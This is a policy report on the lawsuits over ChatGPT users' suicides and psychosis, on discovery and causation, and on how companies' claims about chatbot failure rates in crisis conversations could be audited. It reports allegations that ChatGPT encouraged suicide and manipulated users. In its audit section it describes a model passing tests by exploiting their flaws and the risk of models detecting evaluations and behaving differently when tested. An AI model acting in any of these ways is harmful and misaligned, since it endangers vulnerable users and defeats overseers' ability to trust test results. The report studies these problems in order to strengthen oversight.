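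Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, aged 24. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports her allegation that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. Internal records should confirm or refute this. Carrier also wants a court order making ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm automatically. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version Alice used was no longer available. In July, a man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

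Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list four more private injury suits filed on 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring them, describes three. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. These conversations took place after the October 2025 update that OpenAI said had made bad replies much rarer, so the case concerns newer safeguards than the GPT-4o suits do.

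By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Lawyers had told Schulman in July to expect 50 or more. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

No reported suit over a chatbot user's suicide has reached a verdict. The rulings against OpenAI so far are procedural. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit alongside a related case in state court. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI had argued the two cases were too similar. Courts in California have not decided whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that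 OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings. OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where it is defending suits over a mass shooting. It also argues there that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That defence is less useful when the person harmed is the user.

### What discovery can reach

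The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the first eight California cases would need testimony from at least 20 company employees, and terabytes of records. Four kinds of record matter most:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full conversation log | Every message, referral and gap between sessions | What the user would have done without the chatbot |
| Safeguard records | Risk scores, thresholds, and whether a reviewer saw the case | How often the safeguard fails for other users |
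| Internal tests | Which failures the company had found, and when | The failure rate in real use, if the tests used only hard cases |
| Launch decisions | Who raised concerns, and what managers did about them | Whether a delay or a fix would have prevented this injury |

Families may need a court order even to get a user's chat history. The estate of Soelberg's mother alleges that OpenAI refused to give it his full history.

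A company has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but it may not learn of a user's death for months, and by then its systems may have deleted that user's risk scores. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) advises AI companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product.

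Records about other users are harder to get. Plaintiffs can argue that similar failures show the company knew of a defect, while the company can object that other users' conversations are private and have little to do with the case. The copyright case in which plaintiffs sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations offers a precedent. National Law Review (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but the court ordered it to produce the whole sample. That difference would be crucial in a case about distress, because if OpenAI used its own detector to choose the conversations, it would leave out every user the detector had missed.

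A sample of that size could support an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. If one conversation in 2,000 involved suicidal thoughts, the sample would contain about 10,000 such conversations. But the existing sample is unsuitable because, according to Anderson Kill, it ends in November 2024, months before the harm alleged in the first eight cases, and excludes deleted and temporary chats.

Discovery can also force families to disclose private information. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies. A company that blames other causes will want medical records, school records and messages to friends, and some families may settle or stay silent to avoid handing them over.

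### What becomes public

So far the public has mainly seen the plaintiffs' side of the evidence. Their lawyers chose the most disturbing exchanges to quote in the complaints, while OpenAI's fuller transcripts in Raine are under seal. The internal warnings about GPT-4o remain allegations until someone produces the documents or testifies under oath.

Most material that companies hand over in discovery never enters the public court file. A protective order usually lets a company mark documents as confidential, and the other side can then use them only for the case. California judges need specific reasons to seal evidence that a party files in support of a major motion or uses at trial, so internal records are most likely to become public at trial. Many cases end before then, and a settlement stops discovery and may require the plaintiffs' lawyers to return or destroy what they received. Garcia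 settled, and outsiders still don't know what Character Technologies' own tests found.

Bankruptcy can also cut off access to evidence, because it automatically halts most private suits against the bankrupt company. Anyone still suing Character Technologies would have to pursue the claim, and any records, through the bankruptcy court.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Each claim also requires proof of causation. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, a law firm's analysis of Raine, explains that the court will ask whether the alleged failures were a "substantial factor" in the death. The failures don't have to be the only cause, and a company can't escape liability just because a user was already vulnerable. But a plaintiff generally has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the failures.

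Suicide makes this harder, because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own independent act. Under a 1960 California appeals court decision, someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide. A defendant who was merely careless is generally liable only if the carelessness left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. This may help explain why the Raines now allege intentional misconduct.

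A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, but it can't show what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied well. Studies of many users could help. If a study found how much a harmful reply raises the risk of a suicide attempt, this formula would give the share of attempts that the replies had caused:

share caused = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Suppose a group of users would have made 100 suicide attempts in any case, and harmful replies raise the number to 150. The relative risk is 1.5, so the replies caused a third of the attempts. The odds are therefore two to one that any one person's attempt would have happened anyway. Without other evidence, all 150 families could lose in court, even though the chatbot had caused 50 of the attempts. If the replies tripled the risk instead, all of the families might win, including the third whose relatives would have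 made an attempt regardless.

Evidence about the individual can change those odds. The chatbot is a more likely cause if the user had no earlier suicidal thoughts, as the Habib family alleges, or dropped a plan and returned to it straight after a particular reply. Evidence of long-standing illness or an unrelated crisis would make it a less likely cause. Nobody has yet measured the relative risk needed for the formula. SIM-VAIL's experiment with safer replies can't provide it because the users were simulated.

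### One case and a failure rate

A family that proves causation proves it for only one person. The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often chatbots fail, because it also depends on how many people use the product, how many families find the chats and which cases lawyers accept. The growth from 12 coordinated suits to 33 in ten months therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous.

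Some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the product had no effect. According to the petition for coordination, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, that many people would have roughly 9,500 suicides annually. A few dozen deaths among users are therefore not evidence, on their own, that ChatGPT increases suicides or that it is safe. If it raised the rate among its users by 5 per cent, it would cause about 475 deaths a year, which the national figures alone would probably not reveal.

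Lawsuits can still help outsiders estimate how often a chatbot mishandles users in distress if they reveal the company's own measurements or a random sample of conversations. Judges in large coordinated cases often hold a few test trials first. If the lawyers choose which cases are tried, each side will tend to pick its strongest, and the verdicts will be a poor guide to the rest.

### Whether liability encourages testing

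The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test their chatbots. A company accused of negligence can defend itself by showing that it looked for failures, consulted clinicians and fixed what it found. Under the risk-benefit test, a company with no data may struggle to prove that its design was worth the risk.

The same records can also help plaintiffs. Suppose one company finds that its chatbot fails in 5 per cent of crisis conversations, halves the rate and launches. A second company never measures the rate. If a user of each product dies, the first user's family has a document showing that the company knew about the remaining failures, which could support a claim for punitive damages. The second family has no such document and has to rely on testers and expert witnesses, though the second company may still lose for failing to test.

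Existing law protects companies' safety fixes from use as evidence more than it protects their safety tests. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. California courts apply that rule to negligence claims but not to strict liability claims. Many federal courts don't extend the rule to the tests and investigations that led to the improvement. A court might therefore stop a plaintiff from using OpenAI's October 2025 update to prove that GPT-4o was defective, but allow the plaintiff to use the test results behind the update.

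One remedy would be a legal privilege that keeps a company's critical reviews of its own safety out of court. American hospitals already have a version of this under a 2005 federal law, which lets them send analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation without disclosing them to plaintiffs. The patient's medical records remain available. Supporters argue that staff write more honestly when a lawyer won't quote them later. Opponents answer that families need these documents to prove what a company knew, and that a company could label every embarrassing test a safety review. A narrower privilege could cover analyses that a company shares promptly with an independent body, but not conversation logs, safeguard records or the test results managers used to decide on a launch.

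Another proposal, the 2025 California bill SB 813, originally offered developers a defence against injury suits if an approved private body had certified their model. Such a defence would give companies a reason to invite inspectors in and a clearer idea of what the law expects. But developers could choose their certifier, and a certifier could miss failures, as Facebook's privacy assessors did. Injured users would then be worse off than if there had been no inspection, because the developer could still use the defence.

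The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive penalises companies that fail to disclose evidence. It expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. Companies object that such orders threaten trade secrets, and a startup may find it harder than Google to produce the records. The rule is also less useful if the company never tested its chatbot, because a court can't order it to disclose results that don't exist.

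None of these measures would make the evidence from a settled case public. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and lawmakers have repeatedly proposed a similar rule for federal courts. Defendants argue that secrecy makes cases easier to settle and spares families a trial, and some families want privacy themselves. A settlement can keep the family's records private and still release the company's. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to keep millions of internal documents open to the public, and researchers still use them.

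## What a company's self-report would need before it could be trusted

A self-report can mislead even if every number in it is accurate. Imagine a chatbot that had 10,000 conversations last month with users at real risk. Clinicians who read them all would find a bad reply in 1,500. The company reaches a much lower figure through three choices, none of which involves a false statement:

| Method | Conversations with a bad reply | Conversations examined | Failure rate |
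|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians read every conversation | 1,500 | 10,000 | 15% |
| Count only replies that break a written policy, not missed warning signs | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Also examine only conversations the detector flagged | 240 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Also use a judge model that catches two failures in three | 160 | 8,000 | 2% |

If a company's method gives a failure rate of 8 per cent for the previous version and 2 per cent for the current one, the company can announce a 75 per cent fall in failures. Clinicians might have put the rates at 20 and 15 per cent, which would make the real fall 25 per cent.

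### The evidence that would rule out each problem

| How an accurate report can mislead | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Convenient definition of failure | The rubric and exact measure, published with graded examples |
| Chosen sample | Test conversations that outsiders write and hold; an independent random sample of logs that includes unflagged conversations |
| Friendly grader | Graders who don't know which model wrote a reply; access to their raw grades |
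| Unnamed version | Model version, settings, active safeguards and test dates |
| Relative figure without the absolute rate | Counts of failures and of replies for both versions, with margins of error |
| Unfavourable result left out | Measures fixed in advance; reports of serious incidents |

Companies track so many measures that they need to choose which ones to report before they see the results. Suppose a chatbot has not changed, and each of 20 independent measures has a one-in-20 chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a company that chooses afterwards will usually have an improvement to report. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment that prevents this. The assessors lock the clinical scenarios, expected responses and scoring criteria before they review a system's output.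 The applicant can correct facts but doesn't control the ratings.

A report should also explain which users the test conversations represent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that some tests imitate typical users and others malicious ones. A failure rate from one kind of test is weak evidence of how the chatbot would perform on the other.

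Raw grades let outsiders see how much a result depends on a few judgements. The independent evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and excluding those results cut the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this case and recommends that evaluators show which results they disqualified and why.

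The playbook also asks outside evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the exact system and safeguards, how much effort they spent and how they checked for errors. OpenAI's October 2025 post on distress gives much less of this information for its production figures. In a footnote, the playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendencies, which are what most tests of how chatbots handle distress measure.

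Incident reports can reveal failures too rare to appear in a sample, because a family may find one in a single person's chat history.

### One claim, line by line

OpenAI claimed in October 2025, in short, that undesired replies in production traffic had fallen by 65%. The table lists what a reader would need in order to check it. The cost estimates are rough and assume that clinicians charge $150 an hour and spend five minutes on each conversation.

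| Part of the claim | What is known | What is missing | Who could supply it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "65%" | OpenAI's estimate, given once for psychosis and mania and once for suicide and self-harm | Number of failures counted; margin of error | OpenAI | A few hours, if it kept the counts |
| "fewer" | The comparison is with the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025 | Failure rates before and after; dates of both samples | OpenAI | A few hours |
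| "undesired" | Replies that did not fully comply with OpenAI's internal guides | The guides, with graded examples | OpenAI, with outside clinicians to review them | Weeks of staff time |
| "replies" | For psychosis and mania, replies in "challenging" conversations | What counts as challenging; who or what graded the replies, and how accurately | OpenAI for the grades; outside clinicians for a blind regrade | About $50,000 to $500,000 |
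| "in production traffic" | Real conversations from a "recent" period | Sampling method; conversations the detector missed; effect of routing and other safeguards | Outsiders working inside OpenAI's systems | About $630,000 to read 50,000 unflagged conversations |
| What the claim leaves out | Clinicians found falls of 39% and 52% on these topics, compared with GPT-4o | Needless referrals; serious incidents in the same period | OpenAI, families, clinicians and regulators | Little for existing counts; permanent staff for incident reports |

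The cost of having clinicians regrade replies depends mainly on how rare failures are. Suppose the failure rate fell from 10 to 3.5 per cent. Clinicians who graded 1,000 replies from each version would expect to find 100 failures in the old version and 35 in the new one. They could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen by between 49 and 76 per cent. If the rate fell from 1 to 0.35 per cent, they would need 10,000 replies from each version for similar precision. With two clinicians grading every reply, the cost would rise from about $50,000 to about $500,000. OpenAI could show which case applies by publishing the failure rate for each version.

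It may be too late to audit this claim in full, because users or OpenAI may have deleted some of the conversations behind it. If OpenAI kept the grades, an auditor could at least check the arithmetic. Without such access, independent evaluators must take company reports "at face value", as Kirgis and colleagues write.

### Who could vouch for the result

Checking such a figure takes several kinds of expertise. Clinicians can judge whether the rubric describes good care and whether graders applied it correctly. Statisticians can check the sampling and the margin of error, and testers can check that the app behaves like the version in the report. Because outsiders can't easily see what the list of conversations leaves out, a company officer also has to confirm that it was complete, preferably with a penalty for a false statement.

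*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. It cites evidence from accounting that audits improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. The specialists should come from outside the company's network of advisers, unlike the clinicians who graded OpenAI's replies.

Government institutes could do some of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, offers guidance for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But as Brundage and colleagues note, assessments that draw on companies' private information have mostly covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by models. An institute assessing how chatbots handle users in distress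 would need clinicians as well as engineers.

### Lessons from accounting and medicine

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they question managers, look for odd patterns and report whether anything suggests the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects. With a chatbot, limited assurance might mean reading the company's methods and interviewing its staff. Reasonable assurance would require auditors to draw and grade their own sample of conversations.

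Even the stronger kind can fail. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. After the collapse, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

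Clinical trial registers address the problem of unfavourable results going unpublished. Researchers record a trial's main measure before they start, so readers can see whether they later change it or fail to publish. A 2008 study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by Erick Turner and colleagues, showed the need for this. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, but of those published, 94 per cent appeared positive.

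Registration doesn't work unless someone compares the plan with the results. Ben Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58. A chatbot company could register its measure, sample size and assessment date before each update, but an outsider would still have to check the final report against the plan.

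American drug companies must report serious, unexpected reactions that appear after a drug goes on sale to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. But many reactions never reach a company or regulator. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported.

Individual reports are also better at revealing a strange new effect than an increase in something common. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many patients would have had heart attacks anyway, so individual reports could not show how many the drug had caused. Reports of suicides among chatbot users have the same weakness.

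### Proposals for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing developers of the most capable AI systems, and list facilitation of self-harm among the risks to audit. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from an audit requirement. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). An AAL-1 audit typically takes from a few weeks to a few months, relies heavily on the company's statements and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit lasts at least several months, reruns a sample of the company's own tests and might cost $1 million or more. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today, and AAL-4, which would detect deliberate deception, infeasible.

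They say auditors can detect cherry-picked test results only from AAL-2 upwards. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general, but an audit at that level would therefore miss many of the ways a self-report can mislead. They list models, test records, documents and staff as the typical access for AAL-1 and AAL-2, but an audit of how chatbots handle distress would also need users' conversations.

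Illinois and California have turned parts of this idea into law:

| | Pay and independence | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Fee can't depend on the result; lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company | Increases with the assurance level | Summary or redacted report for the public; full report for the board |
| Illinois, from 2028 | No financial tie except a fee, which can't depend on the result | Reasonably necessary material, unredacted | Redacted report |
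| California, for children's safety | No interests likely to impair independence; no job talks with the company during the audit | Documents reasonably needed, which the company may keep on its premises | High-level summary by the company |

The Illinois rules on pay and access come from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation. But the law centres on catastrophic risk, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, so a company could probably pass its Illinois audit without anyone examining how its chatbot treats suicidal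 users.

The Illinois law also requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Because the law focuses on catastrophic risks, one user's suicide may not qualify.

In September 2026 California enacted two bills on auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors. AB 1405 also limits conflicts of interest and protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. Because AB 1405 passed, its conflict-of-interest limits should also apply to SB 1119's audits, but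 the requirement to sign under penalty of perjury should not.

Even if auditors' fees can't depend on the result, auditors will still hope that the company hires them again. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead, though they say there is little evidence on which works best. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid for by AI companies, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies would also have to give up control over which auditors the fund hires. The forum's own *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is more cautious and supports outside assessments "where appropriate".

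There are also few people to do the work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Few of them are likely to be clinicians.

### A scale of trust

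The scale below ranks the evidence behind a claim. One company can appear at several steps, because it may support some claims better than others.

| Step | Evidence | Current example | Why it ranks no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare assertion | A statement without a figure | Google's statement that it trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs | Outsiders have no result to check |
| 2. Unsupported figure | A number without the information needed to interpret it | OpenAI's 65% fall in production traffic | No absolute rate, rubric or sampling method |
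| 3. Documented company test | Absolute scores, named models and a described method | OpenAI's system cards; Anthropic's 2025 scores for Claude | The company chose the conversations and the grader |
| 4. Outside test | Outsiders run the test and publish their methods | Transluce's simulated users; Common Sense Media's test accounts | Staged conversations can't show the failure rate in real use |
| 5. Partly independent check of real conversations | Some outside scrutiny of a sample from actual use | Slingshot's audit of Ash | Company staff led it, and clinicians read only conversations that a judge model had flagged |
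| 6. Independent reproduction | Outsiders draw and grade their own sample of real conversations | None from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Slingshot | – |

OpenAI's forecast of disallowed mental health replies belongs at step 3 even though it started from real conversations, because OpenAI controlled both the sample and the grading. The audit of Ash ranks higher because it had outside co-authors and an ethics review. For that audit, Stamatis and colleagues also had two psychologists classify each conversation sent for review, with a third to settle disagreements.

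The scale shows how much a reader has to take on trust, not whether a result is favourable or correct. An outside test with a poor script can be on a higher step than a company's excellent internal test.

### Gaming, privacy, cost and clinical disagreement

Companies can object that published tests are easier to game. Secret tests reduce that risk, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to keep evaluators' tests private from the companies. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on those tests without consent. They also suggest that auditors add distinctive marker data to the tests, which could later reveal whether a model was trained on them.

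Keeping a test secret doesn't help if a model can recognise it from its style. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call deception in safety evaluations the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars used software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A model that can detect when it is being tested could produce similarly misleading results without anyone at the company intending it. Independent samples of real conversations are the best protection because the conversations aren't staged.

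Letting outsiders read those conversations raises a serious privacy objection, but most of the standard doesn't require it. Companies can release grades without the text, provided they remove details that could identify someone. Auditors need to read messages only to check the grading and look for missed cases. A company that refused to give them that access could still reach step 3.

Cost is a bigger problem for small firms. A software trade group raised concerns that audits are expensive and the audit industry is still developing, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405. At $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-1 audit would cost 6 to 12 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $5 million, but about 0.1 per cent for one earning $500 million. An audit limited to distress might cost less, but small firms would still pay a larger share of their revenue.

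Exempting small firms altogether would leave out some companion chatbots whose users are especially vulnerable. A fairer rule would require every company to publish its counts, versions, dates and serious incidents, because a company can't show it has reduced its failures without counting them. Only companies above a threshold based on users, risk and revenue would need a full audit. A shared fund could pay for occasional audits of smaller products.

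Experts' disagreement over clinical standards, including what counts as a crisis and how hard a chatbot should press someone to seek help, is harder to fix. A company can publish separate results for crisis referrals, safety questions, harmful content and needless alarm, so readers can decide how much weight to give each. It can also show how the results change under stricter or looser standards.

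Suppose three clinicians grade the same 1,000 replies. At least one of them calls 120 replies bad, at least two call 70 bad, and all three call 30 bad. The failure rate is 12, 7 or 3 per cent, depending on how much agreement the company requires. If an update halves all three figures, the chatbot has improved by all three standards. If the 3 per cent figure falls while the 12 per cent figure rises, the clinicians need to examine the disputed replies before the company claims an improvement.
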